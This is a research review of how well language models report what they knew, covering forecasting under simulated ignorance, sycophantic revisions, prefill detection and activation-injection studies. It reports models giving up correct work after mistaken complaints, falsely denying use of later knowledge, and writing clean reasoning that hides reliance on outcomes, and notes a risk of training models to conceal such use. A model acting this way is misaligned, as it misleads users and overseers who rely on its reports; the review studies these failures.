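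Someone also has to choose what to delete. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, point out that anyone with access to a model can run a changed prompt instead of asking the model to predict the result. But they needed another AI agent to work out which changes were worth trying. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. The agent found that renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to one in 30.

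A fresh copy also lacks any useful work the model did earlier in the conversation, which can be an advantage when the aim is an independent opinion. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a new session reviews finished work without being told that the same model produced it. But if the earlier work included tests and checks, it may be better to keep a record of them, as long as the model writes it before the new information arrives.

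Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tried this on five Gemini models. Each model recorded the main claims in its work, the evidence for them and its confidence in each. A simulated user then complained, and the model followed a rule for when to keep, check or change its work. When the complaint was mistaken, models without a record spoiled 54.7% of correct reports, compared with 12.0% when they wrote the record before the complaint and 45.3% when they wrote the same kind of record afterwards. When the complaint was justified, models that wrote the record first still fixed 23 of 25 faulty reports, compared with 24 of 25 without a record.

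The late record had the same form and came with the same rule, so timing caused the difference. But even an early record can become contaminated in a long exchange. Bui found that models sometimes copied a mistaken complaint into a later record as if it were established fact.

### The copy's behaviour and the model's self-knowledge

When a model repeats the answer of a fresh copy, its report becomes more accurate, but only because it has read that answer. It could repeat a different model's answer in the same way. Asking a fresh copy therefore improves decisions without showing that the model has any more self-knowledge.

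A correct guess made without the copy would not show that a model can report what it knew either, because the model can predict its own behaviour from what it knows about AI systems in general. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this on twelve model configurations, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. The models predicted how often they would behave in certain ways, such as giving in to a user who wrongly disagrees. When the models were shown the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with their behaviour, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When they were asked about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28.

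On DiscrimEval, the source of Christian and Mazor's cases, both correlations were 0.26. The models differed considerably from one another on that test, so each had distinctive behaviour to predict, but asking about "you" did not elicit knowledge of it. Asking this way did make the answers more flattering. Across the tests of harmful behaviour, models estimated their own rates to be 15 percentage points lower than those of a generic AI agent.

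Zeng and colleagues compared models trained to predict how an edit would change a model's answers, and found no consistent advantage for models predicting themselves. Qwen could predict the effect on Llama's answers better than Llama could, although one other pair of models did show an advantage for self-prediction.

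## When the outcome is already in the model's training data

If the outcome was in the model's training data, a fresh copy can't provide a forecast from before the outcome, because every copy has had the same training. The researcher has to ask the model to answer as if it had not been trained on the outcome.

Economists and forecasters usually judge a forecasting method by trying it on the past. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) describes the standard procedure for economic models: fit the model to data up to some date, forecast the next period, move the date forward and repeat. Retraining a large language model for every date would cost far too much, and waiting for new events can take years. The most recent models also have the fewest past events to be tested on that fall after their training data ends, because that data runs closest to the present. So researchers often tell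 the model that today is some past date and that it must not use any later knowledge.

Answering under such an instruction is called simulated ignorance. True ignorance means the model's training data ended before the outcome was known. If simulated ignorance works, its forecasts should be no better than those made in true ignorance.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* points out that training text includes accounts written after the event, so a model learns about a company's loan announcement together with the jump in its share price that followed. The outcome may therefore affect what the model "remembers" about the earlier date, even when it never states the outcome.

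### Nine models and 477 forecasting questions

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of ignorance directly in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They gave nine models, all released in 2025 or earlier, 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. The answers to 201 of the questions came out before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs (the dates when their training data ends), and the answers to the other 276 came out after the latest.

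Each model made forecasts in four conditions, either directly or after reasoning step by step, and with or without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. That date precedes every answer, so under the instruction the 201 earlier questions test simulated ignorance and the 276 later ones test true ignorance. The researchers ran each question three times per condition and averaged the forecasts.

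They scored forecasts with the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$B = (p - y)^2$$

A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The main measure is the gap

$$\Delta = \bar{B}_{\text{later}} - \bar{B}_{\text{earlier}}$$

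between the average scores on the two sets of questions. It should be about zero if the models can set aside what they know.

The instruction closed 48% of the gap, so the models kept about half of the advantage they got from knowing the outcomes. All nine still did better on the earlier questions. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events, such as elections, leave a stronger trace in the weights.

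Reasoning step by step under the instruction changed the scores very little. Three of the models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) had training designed to make them reason at length, and their gaps were larger than those of the other six. GPT-4o also checked the written reasoning for contradictions and for facts from after the cutoff date. All the figures below are for answers given under the instruction:

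| | Three reasoning-trained models | Six other models |
|---|---|---|
| Gap when forecasting directly | 0.086 | 0.064 |
| Gap when reasoning first | 0.097 | 0.067 |
| Reasoning with no later facts | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| Reasoning with no logical faults | 99.4% | 96.7% |

Li and colleagues propose that reasoning training rewards both correct answers and tidy explanations, so a model learns to write a compliant argument that leads to the answer it already has. The experiment doesn't test this. One group has only three models, so its larger gap could mean that those models remember more outcomes, and the groups' use of later facts differs by just 0.6 percentage points. There is stronger evidence that nearly all the reasoning looked clean in both groups while their forecasts still benefited from the outcomes. People who checked 36 samples agreed with GPT-4o on 94% of them, so the automatic check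 probably didn't miss many open breaches.

Some breaches were obvious. Asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 100% and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified. In other answers, the text doesn't show whether the model used later knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by the start of 2024, writing that such ceasefires are rare and offering 10% to 20% as a rough starting point. A careful forecaster in January 2023 could have written the same thing and settled on 4%, but so could someone who knew that the war had gone on.

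### Whether the later questions were harder

The gap could also arise if the later questions were harder to forecast. Human forecasters on Metaculus provide one check. Using only their forecasts from the first two weeks of each question, Li and colleagues found Brier scores of 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one, so people found them about equally hard. (The models' scores in this comparison are 0.11 and 0.24. That gap is too wide to match the gaps under the instruction, so these scores presumably come from runs without it.)

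A second check uses questions from the last quarter of 2024. These fall within the training data of DeepSeek-V3.2 but after the September 2024 cutoff of GPT-5.1:

| Questions | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | 0.136 | 0.204 |
| Answers later than the model's own cutoff | 0.23 | 0.21 |

Along with the human scores, the two models' results make question difficulty an unlikely explanation for most of the gap. If the late-2024 questions were simply hard, both models should have struggled with them. DeepSeek-V3.2 did much better on them than GPT-5.1, even though it was slightly the worse forecaster when it could not know the answers. Each model's scores also worsened abruptly at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2, rather than at a shared date.

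It is less certain that DeepSeek-V3.2 drew on the outcomes themselves. Its training data also covered the autumn of 2024, so it may have known the situation just before each question closed. Li and colleagues reply that the questions fell one to three months from each model's cutoff, but they fell before one cutoff and after the other, so the similar distance doesn't give the models equal background knowledge. Using either kind of knowledge breaks the instruction, but only knowledge of the outcome would produce hindsight bias in Fischhoff's sense, and we can't tell from the Brier scores which kind the model used.

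### Direct questions and indirect ones

Instructions to ignore later knowledge work much better when a question asks for that knowledge directly. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested three kinds of question. Some asked about facts that had changed, such as who was president of the United States. Others asked for the meaning of words like "TikTok", which once meant only the sound of a clock. The third kind depended on a later event without mentioning it. With a 2018 cutoff, for example, a model should say that the Tokyo Olympics would take place in 2020, because nobody then knew that a pandemic would delay them to 2021. Three models changed their answers as required on an average of 82.5% of the factual questions and 70.0% of the word meanings, but only 19.2% of the indirect questions.

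Models trained to reason did far better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 70%, compared with about 14% for DeepSeek-V3, which seems to contradict the larger gaps that Li and colleagues found. But the Olympics question has a definite answer that a model can work out from the four-year cycle. It can even use its knowledge of the delay to avoid saying 2021. A model can't work out a forecast this way, because it has to produce the probability it would have given before learning the outcome, and it can't derive that probability from the outcome.

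Better prompts help somewhat. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models restate their cutoff date in a sentence and then recall relevant facts, with dates, before answering. On the indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4%, while telling it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%. These rates are not comparable with the earlier ones because they selected and scored the questions differently. They also named 900 historical events and asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each had ever occurred, with a cutoff in the year of the event or up to nine years before it. The combined prompt raised the share of correct denials from 72.0% to 89.5%.

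### Checking first that the model knows

Obeying the instruction is informative only if the model knew the outcome. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) checked this with a memory-checking question, a method borrowed from research on hindsight bias. Before the main test, they asked each model for the fact with no cutoff and kept only the items the model got right. Fischhoff and Beyth had a similar reason for asking their students which events they thought had happened.

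In one task, models had to give the exact date of an unexpected event, with "today" set to a week, a month or a year before it. When the stated date was 11 January 2012, GPT-4o answered that the Costa Concordia had run aground on 13 January. When explicitly told not to use later information, GPT-4o still revealed 38.0% of the dates it knew if the stated date was a week before the event, and 3.5% if it was a year before. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 97.7% and 71.7%.

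Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, later ran an expanded version of this task on newer models. The share of dates they gave away was:

| Model | Cutoff 1 day before | 14 days before | 30 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 13.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 11.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 41.8% | 40.5% |

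Telling the model to "Use only information available before" a date worked better than telling it to "Assume today is" that date, and the instruction worked better when it came before the question than after it.

These rates probably overstate the problem. Asking when a ship ran aground reveals that it did. The *ExAnte* prompt also tells the model to answer honestly and to say "I don't know" only if it does not know, so a model that knows the answer receives conflicting instructions.

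Predicting stock prices is closer to real forecasting. Liu and colleagues asked for the price of a large technology company's shares a year after the cutoff, and counted an answer within 3% of the true price as a leak. The instruction reduced GPT-4o's leaks from 86.6% to 7.2%. But the average distance between its answers and human analysts' forecasts grew from 72 to 491, so it had stopped giving the true price but wasn't giving sensible forecasts either. A low leak rate can therefore mean just that the model is avoiding the true answer. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, leaks fell from 36.2% to 5.9% while the distance from the analysts' forecasts rose only from 78 to 85, which looks more like genuine forecasting.

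### Changing the date and keeping the numbers

Eliseev and Seleznev found a way to test forecasts without knowing what the right forecast would have been. They gave a model three figures for the US economy and asked where interest rates, inflation or growth would be a year later. One version of the prompt was dated May 2005, and the other had the same figures but was dated February 2030. In both versions, they told the model to use no knowledge of the world from after May 2002, apart from the figures. A model that obeyed would have no reason to treat the two dates differently, so its forecasts should follow the same distribution in both versions.

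They repeated this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, drawing 100 forecasts for each version, with three open models (Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1). All three models failed for all three variables. The forecasts differed most around the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and the 2020 pandemic. A second test, which moved the cutoff up to the forecast date, gave similar results, but in that test a model may legitimately have more information about the economy in 2005 than in 2030.

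For November 2008, all three models forecast lower numbers under the real date than under the false one. Kimi-K2 often referred openly to events after its cutoff, while DeepSeek-V3.1 often did not. DeepSeek-V3.1's explanation cited low growth and a very low interest rate as signs of a recession, which sounds like a reasonable inference from the figures. But when the same figures were dated 2030, its explanation gave rising inflation as the greater danger. The date's influence was apparent only from comparing the two explanations, since the one for 2008 gave no sign of it.

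A model might react to dates for other reasons, such as treating 2030 as unusual. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by varying the future date up to 2035. They found some sensitivity to the choice of date, including a seasonal pattern in Qwen3, but it was mostly much smaller than the difference between real and false dates. The test also doesn't measure how much the models knew about what came next, because the cutoff was three years before the real date and a model could fail just by using news from 2003 to 2005.

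Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, extended the idea to 15 models from seven developers. Each model saw US economic data for one of 258 months and proposed eight trading ideas, each with a direction. Jia removed the date, stated it, stated it along with other identifying context, or replaced it with a date five and a half years away. The basic measure is how much more often a model predicts a fall in 11 crisis months than in 36 calm ones. From this and two memory tests, Jia calculates six figures for each model:

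| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Date trigger | How much stating the date widens the difference between crisis and calm months |
| Transplant | How far the pessimism follows a false date instead of the data |
| Placebo | The effect of stating the date for months the model cannot remember |
| Date recovery | How often the model can work out the date from the data alone |
| Effective cutoff | The last month whose outcome the model still recalls |
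| Dissociation | Whether the link between recall and correct calls differs between predicted rises and predicted falls |

Stating the date made all six 2026 models and four of the five 2025 models more pessimistic about crisis months relative to calm ones. None of the three 2024 models that Jia could measure did this. The pessimism also followed false dates. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference between crisis and calm months was 49.5 percentage points larger when Jia sorted the answers by the false dates than by the true ones.

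Remembering an outcome was separate from using it in a forecast. Llama 3.1 70B could recall past outcomes, but stating the date did not change its forecasts in this way. Qwen3.6-27B could identify the year of undated figures only 9% of the time, but its date trigger, the effect of stating the date on its forecasts, was 19.3 points. A memory check like the one in *ExAnte* is therefore necessary, but it doesn't show that the memory will affect forecasts.

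Many people were gloomy in October 2008 without knowing what would follow, so the pessimism isn't always hindsight. Jia therefore describes the effect as knowledge of the period, which may not include the outcome. The measure can also be fragile. Running the same Qwen weights at a different numerical precision reduced the date trigger from 19.3 points to 5.6.

The effective cutoff matters for any study that relies on a model not knowing the outcome. To find it, Jia gave a model only a month and asked 20 times how the market had moved, then looked for the month when the model stopped recalling an answer. Across 12 models, this ranged from December 2023 to October 2025. It was often earlier than the developer's stated cutoff, by six months for GPT-5.5 and by seven to eight months for two versions of Gemini 2.5. A study that divides questions at the stated cutoff may therefore count some outcomes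 as known when the model never learned them, which would make the measured gap too small.

Using the same cutoff date for every model can cause the opposite mistake. One model seemed able to date 11 of 16 months that it supposedly could not have seen. After Jia excluded the months that the model still remembered, the model dated only 3 of the remaining 8.

### What models say about their own leaks

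*ExAnte* tests self-report directly. The researchers asked GPT-4o to list notable computer science papers as of a past date, then asked whether its answer had relied on later information. In 294 trials, the reply was no 161 times and yes 44 times. The other 89 replies were failures. About 80% of the lists contained at least one paper from after the cutoff, so only about 59 were clean. Even if all the clean lists were among the 161 denials, about 100 of those denials were false.

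Many of these false denials may be mistakes about dates. GPT-4o denied a leak after listing the paper on BERT, an early language model, under a cutoff of July 2018. The paper appeared that October, and a model can easily know a paper's year without knowing the month. To answer correctly, GPT-4o needed to know when each paper came out, and it may have had no information about how it had produced the list.

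Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, checked the claims externally instead. Their system, TimeSPEC, splits a model's explanation into single claims and searches the web for the earliest date on which each could have been known. If any claim fails, the model tries again with new searches. The final prediction is supposed to rest only on claims that passed. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on basketball players' salaries and on ranking groups of five stocks by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020, when the pandemic upset the markets:

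| Method | Salaries: leaked claims | Salaries: relative error | Stocks: leaked claims | Stocks: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 23.0% | 0.256 | 17.1% | 0.543 |
| Instruction to use earlier information only | 15.3% | 0.344 | 3.4% | 0.523 |
| TimeSPEC | 5.3% | 0.379 | 0.1% | 0.167 |

On stocks, the instruction removed four fifths of the leaked claims, and the model mostly stopped mentioning the pandemic, but its rankings changed little and stayed almost as accurate. The correlation dropped only when the model had to base its prediction on checked claims. On salaries, the instruction made the estimates clearly worse, even though most of the leaked claims remained. The number of leaks in the text is therefore a poor guide to how much the outcome affects the prediction.

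The figure of 0.167 may differ from what Claude would have achieved without knowing the outcomes. TimeSPEC restricts the final step to a short list of retrieved facts, which could weaken an honest forecast too. That step also uses the same model weights and relies on an instruction to use only those facts.

The stock rankings and the 2008 forecasts point to the same problem for self-report. Without any attempt to deceive, a model can follow the instruction in everything it writes, truthfully report that it cited no later fact, and still give an estimate that depends on the outcome. An instruction can change what the model mentions without changing how its weights affect the estimate, and a reader can't tell from the explanation whether this has happened. Written reasoning can misdescribe how a model reached its answer in other settings too.

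### Training a model not to know

Ding and colleagues tried to reduce leaks through training. They showed Qwen2.5-7B questions with a cutoff date and a proposed answer, and used example judgments written by GPT-5.4 to train it to judge whether that answer was available at the time and explain why. Although the method never trains Qwen to produce answers, it reduced the leak rate on questions about the dates of events from 76.75% to 0.75%. Ordinary training on correct answers reduced it only to 35.5%. In short factual summaries of Wikipedia topics, Ding and colleagues' method reduced leaks less, from 21.8% to 14.0%.

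This is a large improvement, but only in what the model states. Ding and colleagues did not test whether forecasts stopped reflecting the outcomes, and the stock rankings suggest that forecasts can reflect outcomes the model doesn't state. Liu and colleagues warn that people could use the *ExAnte* data, on which this training builds, to make models that conceal their use of later knowledge. Such a model and one that really sets the knowledge aside could both have a leak rate near zero. Comparing Brier scores, as Li and colleagues did, could help to tell them apart.

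The more thorough solution is to train a model only on text from before a given date. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents chatbots of this kind, including one trained on nothing written after 1999. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each with 1.3 billion parameters and about 100 billion tokens of training text. The later training that teaches them to follow instructions also uses no documents from after each model's cutoff, since a single newer example could reveal later events. Tests of how well each model predicts text from different years confirm that its knowledge stops at its cutoff.

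Such models can't leak information that wasn't in their training data, but they are weak. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) scaled them to 4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. These models approach Gemma 3 4B and the original LLaMA 7B in common-sense reasoning and language comprehension, but both of those are small, and LLaMA dates from 2023.

Date-limited models are useful for measuring how much later knowledge inflates a forecast. In *DatedGPT*, models whose training data covered the outcome period earned an extra 0.264 percentage points of return for each standard deviation of their prediction signal. Date-limited models are less useful for checking another model's hindsight report, because they have different weights. A model whose training data ends in 2019 can show what a forecaster who didn't know the outcome might have said about the markets in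 2020, but not what Claude Sonnet 4 would have said. To get Claude's own forecast without hindsight, a researcher has to ask it about an event after its training data ended, record the forecast, and only then put the outcome into the conversation.

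## Telling its own earlier output and knowledge from what it was given

When a conversation contains both a model's forecast and the outcome, the model can report the forecast correctly only if it can tell which of the two it produced. The chemistry question raises the same problem, because "I knew that already" is partly a claim about where information came from, and a model that has just read the solution may treat it as something it knew beforehand.

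Reality monitoring is psychologists' term for the human ability to tell whether a memory comes from something perceived or something imagined. People are good at this but far from perfect. In tests with pairs of words, they often think they saw a word that they had come up with themselves.

### Words the model chose and words the user supplied

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave a version of this test to six open models: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 and four versions of Gemma 3. On half the trials, the model received a complete pair, such as "needle" and "thread", and had to copy the second word. On the other half, it received only "needle" and had to add a second word. It then rated how closely related the two words were, reported whether the second word was its own or the user's, and rated its confidence in that judgment from 1 to 6.

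When all of this happened within a single trial, the models correctly identified 100% of their own words. That score alone doesn't show that they could tell their words from the user's, because a model that labelled every word as its own would also get 100%, and these models did lean towards that answer. When the steps of a trial came in separate turns, Gemma 3 12B correctly identified only 47.9% of the user's words and labelled the rest as its own, while Llama 3.3 70B identified all of the user's words.

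Some of the errors began before the question about the source, when the model failed to copy the user's word and wrote a different one. Ranjan and colleagues call this a reading hallucination. Gemma 3 12B did this on 63.2% of the trials with supplied words when everything came in one turn. In these cases, "my own word" is arguably the right answer, but the scoring counts it as wrong. Poor copying doesn't explain all the errors. With separate turns, Gemma 3 12B miscopied only 10.4% of the words, yet it identified the source of just 53.5% of those it had copied correctly.

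A second experiment put a delay between the words and the questions about them. The model worked through 10 or 20 pairs, and only then did the questions about sources begin. The average scores were:

| After the delay | Own words identified | User's words identified |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% |
| Feedback on each answer | 56.7% | 56.5% |

Again, neither column means much alone. A model that attributed every word to the user would score 0% on its own words and 100% on the user's. Psychologists separate the ability to tell two sources apart from a preference for one answer with a measure called $d'$:

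$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of its own words that the model claims, $F$ is the share of the user's words that it claims, and $z$ converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A $d'$ of zero means the model cannot tell the sources apart. Without feedback, the averages are $H = 0.385$ and $F = 0.237$, so $d'$ is about 0.4. A judge with that $d'$ and no preference for either answer would be right about 58% of the time.

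Individual models varied widely around the average. Without feedback, most had a $d'$ near zero, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.01 after 10 pairs and 1.62 after 20. A score of 2.01 corresponds to about 84% accuracy with no preference for either answer. At the other extreme, one version of Gemma 3 27B attributed all its own words to the user in 376 of 400 runs.

With the delay, most of these models switched from tending to claim words to tending to disown them. People also tend to disown words in this kind of test. Disowning is the opposite of the mistake behind "I knew that already". Without feedback, the models claimed about 24% of the user's words and disowned about 62% of their own.

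Feedback had odd effects. Gemma 3 12B's $d'$ fell to −0.95 with 10 pairs, so it could partly tell the sources apart but tended to mislabel them. Llama 3.3 70B's rose to 2.28, but it then tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right (an AUROC of 0.34).

The comparison with human memory is limited because the "delay" between the word pairs and the later questions was only more text in the same conversation. The model's turn contained the second word in both kinds of trial, since the model had to copy the words it was given. To tell the trials apart, it only had to check whether the user's turn contained the word too, which a simple text search could do perfectly. The experiment therefore tests how well a model checks a transcript. Neither Llama's success nor the other models' failures show whether a model kept any trace of having chosen a word.

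The researchers also used the default context length of the software that ran the models. If that was too short for the longer runs, some early pairs may have dropped out of the context window, and no model could have recognised those.

### Read in the document or recalled from training

The chemistry question concerns a fact the model may have known, which is harder to trace than a word it wrote. If a user pastes in an encyclopedia article about Canberra and asks for the capital of Australia, the model may take "Canberra" from the article or from its weights, and the reply will look the same either way.

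Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, point out that researchers can often see which source a model followed when a document contradicts what it learned in training. If an article named Sydney as Australia's capital, the model's reply would show whether it had relied on the article. When the two sources agree, the reply doesn't show which one the model used. Asking the model doesn't resolve this, because it can say "I took that from the article" whether or not it did.

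A fresh copy without the article can show whether the model would have answered correctly unaided, but not which source it used when it had both. For that, Yu and colleagues turned to the activations. They ran a model once with a passage in its context and once without it. At each of several layers, they took the activations at the last token and calculated

$$s_\ell = (h_\ell^{\text{with}} - h_\ell^{\text{without}}) \cdot v_\ell$$

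where $h_\ell$ is the vector of activations at layer $\ell$, and $v_\ell$ is the direction in which these differences vary most across a sample of passages. This reduces each layer to a single number. A classifier then used the numbers to decide whether the model had met the passage in training. The idea is that a familiar passage should change the activations differently from a new one.

They tested nine versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 on 250 short Wikipedia passages. The half from before March 2017 counted as familiar, and the half from after the start of February 2018 counted as new. The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across the models. Methods based only on how predictable the passage was to the model reached 0.55 to 0.60. In three models, choosing new passages on topics similar to the familiar ones changed the result by less than 0.06.

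The dates cast some doubt on this result. All nine models came out in 2024, and their developers had very probably trained them on Wikipedia articles written after February 2018. If so, many of the "new" passages were familiar too, and the classifier may have learned to tell older subject matter from newer. Matching the topics would only partly prevent this. The classifier also did well on a collection of books, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97 in three models, but it fell to chance (0.48 to 0.55) on a third set of passages. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the way that set divides familiar passages from new ones. Another possible explanation is that the classifier relied on a clue, such as age, that those passages lacked.

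Even perfect labels of what a model saw in training wouldn't establish that it answered from memory, because it may still have used the copy of the passage in its prompt. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and call their method a first step that detects exposure in training but can't certify the source of any one answer. They propose building cases in which the source is known, such as invented facts, which can come only from the document, and facts the document omits, which can come only from the weights. But a classifier trained on these cases would then have to classify the case that matters here, in which the model has both sources and there is no known right answer to check the classifier against.

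The experiment also didn't test self-report, because a separate classifier read the model's activations and nobody asked the model where its information had come from. It shows at most that the activations contain a sign of familiarity that a truthful report could use.

### Whether the model meant to say "bread"

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked models about the word they had been about to produce. Lindsey gave a Claude model a short sentence, such as one about a crooked painting, and told it to reply immediately with the word it thought of. Lindsey prefilled the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", in place of its own answer, then asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The models typically called it an accident, which was correct.

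To give that answer, a model needs some estimate of how likely it had been to say "bread". Lindsey describes two ways it could get one. It could recompute the estimate by rereading the sentence and working out what it would have said, or it could consult a stored intention, since the activations computed before the answer already contain a prediction of the next word. Methods in between are also possible, because a model can draw on anything from the raw text to a nearly finished prediction.

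Both routes lead to the same reply, so questions alone can't separate them. Lindsey therefore used concept injection, adding the pattern for "bread" at the tokens of the sentence, which come before the prefill, without changing the visible conversation. A model that worked only from the text should still have disowned the word, but the injection made the model more likely to say it had meant "bread". The model also made up reasons why the sentence had brought bread to mind.

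Lindsey tested 50 random pairings of a sentence and a word, at five injection strengths and at layers throughout the model. He scored how often the model called the word an accident. Injection had the strongest effect at a layer slightly over halfway through Claude Opus 4.1. It had no effect at a layer about two thirds of the way through, although that layer worked best when the model had to report an injected concept without any prefill. Among nine Claude models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many of the others showed a smaller one.

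Two controls make the result more convincing. Injecting the pattern for another word did not make the models accept "bread" as often, so the content of the pattern mattered. This helps answer the objection that models detect only that something is unusual, which *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) raises about injected concepts in open models. Timing also mattered, because Lindsey found no similar effect when he injected the "bread" pattern after the prefill, while the model was processing the question about it. If the pattern had merely made the model more likely to accept anything related to bread, the later injection should have worked too.

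These results are strong evidence against the model recomputing its estimate from the raw text alone, but weaker evidence for a stored intention. The injection may have changed how the model represented the sentence, so that a crooked painting seemed related to bread. The model could then have recomputed what it would have said from that altered representation. A commenter on *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models*, a LessWrong post about the paper, suggested much the same explanation. Lindsey checked that the models could still copy out the sentence word for word under injection. This rules out the possibility that "bread" had replaced the text, but the model could still have falsely associated the sentence with bread.

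One way to test this would be to ask the model, under the same injection, whether "bread" would be a natural response from someone else who had read the sentence. If the injection raised that judgment just as much, it would have changed what the sentence seemed to be about, and we would not need to suppose that the model consulted its own intention.

A model can access its earlier state even if the software discards the cache between turns, because processing the same text again restores the same activations. A correct answer that appears later in the text cannot change them. People have no such protected copy of what they thought before they learned the answer. It is still unclear how much a model's report draws on these activations.

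### Swapping the stored activations

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied longer answers with Llama 3.1 70B. They first checked whether the model settles on a topic before it starts to write. They gave it eight open requests, such as thinking of a food and explaining why it was interesting, and sampled 50 answers to each. The chat version's choices were much more concentrated than those of the version trained only to predict text, so in effect it had mostly settled on a food before writing the first word.

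G. and Lindsey then had the chat version answer a request and report whether somebody else had written the start of its answer. When the user asked for any food and a prefill began the answer with haggis, the model usually noticed. They next replaced the cached activations for the user's request with those from a more specific one, "Describe haggis". The answer and its own activations stayed as they were. The swap reversed the model's reports:

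| How the answer began | Report before the swap | Report after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose its own topic | Not prefilled | Prefilled, in all eight topics |
| A prefill chose the topic | Prefilled, with a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 in five topics | Probability below 0.01 in four topics and 0.16 in the other |

Eight out of eight is slightly generous, because it counts a topic if the swap worked at any of the points they tried. When they made the swap at the first token of the answer, it worked for five topics. The second row covers only the five topics in which short prefills reliably triggered detection.

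The swap also worked when made after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. The model therefore seems to have worked out the verdict when asked, by comparing the stored activations for the request with the answer that followed. It can't have relied on a label attached during writing that marked the text as its own. If it did make this comparison, it retrieved some of the evidence but reconstructed the conclusion, much as a person might infer they wrote an old note by comparing it with what they remember of that day.

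However, the swap changed the request as well as the intention. Once "Describe haggis" is in the cache, the model may call an answer about pizza prefilled simply because it doesn't fit the request, and accept an answer about haggis because it does. Both results could occur even if the model had stored no plan of its own.

The detections without any swap are harder to explain this way, because haggis is a good reply to a request for any food. The model may have compared haggis with the food it would have chosen, or noticed that "Haggis is" starts the answer abruptly. A cleaner test would swap activations between two conversations that contain the same open request but lead the model to choose different foods, perhaps because of an earlier remark.

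Models also react to foreign text when nobody asks about it. G. and Lindsey measured how uncertain a model was about each next token with the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. It is zero when one token is certain, and higher when many are plausible. Five models each read answers to the same 20 prompts, some written by themselves and some by the other four. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

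G. and Lindsey found that a model's verdict about a prefill doesn't rest on this same reaction. They had identified the directions in the activations that encode entropy and surprise (how improbable the latest token was). When they applied only the part of the swap along those directions, the verdict didn't change, but the rest of the swap reproduced the full effect. So a model can treat text as foreign in what it writes next and still report that the text is its own.

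### Detection rates by model

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured how often models notice text in their own turns that they did not write. They used ordinary conversations and did not alter the models' activations. They wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it made the same choice across all seven wordings. They then gave the model conversations in which its reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier reply contained text it had not written. Afterwards, they asked whether all of its earlier content was its own, and the model had to reply "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

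When the foreign text gave reasons against its usual choice, Claude Opus 4.5 detected it in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text appeared. It never labeled its own text as foreign. Wang and colleagues report a balanced accuracy, which averages the share of foreign text and the share of its own text that a model identifies correctly. For Opus 4.5 this is 55% to 68%, where guessing gives 50%.

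The other models varied widely. The last two columns of the table show how much the odds of detection rose when another model had rephrased the foreign text, and when the text opposed the model's own preference:

| Model | Foreign text detected | Own text disowned | Another model's style | Opposed preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9% to 35% | 0% | × 4.7 | × 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Above chance | Up to 4.0% | × 5.7 | × 1.8 |
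| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Above chance | Near 0% | × 22.7 | × 1.7 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Above chance | Up to 7.9% | × 1.0 | × 3.7 |
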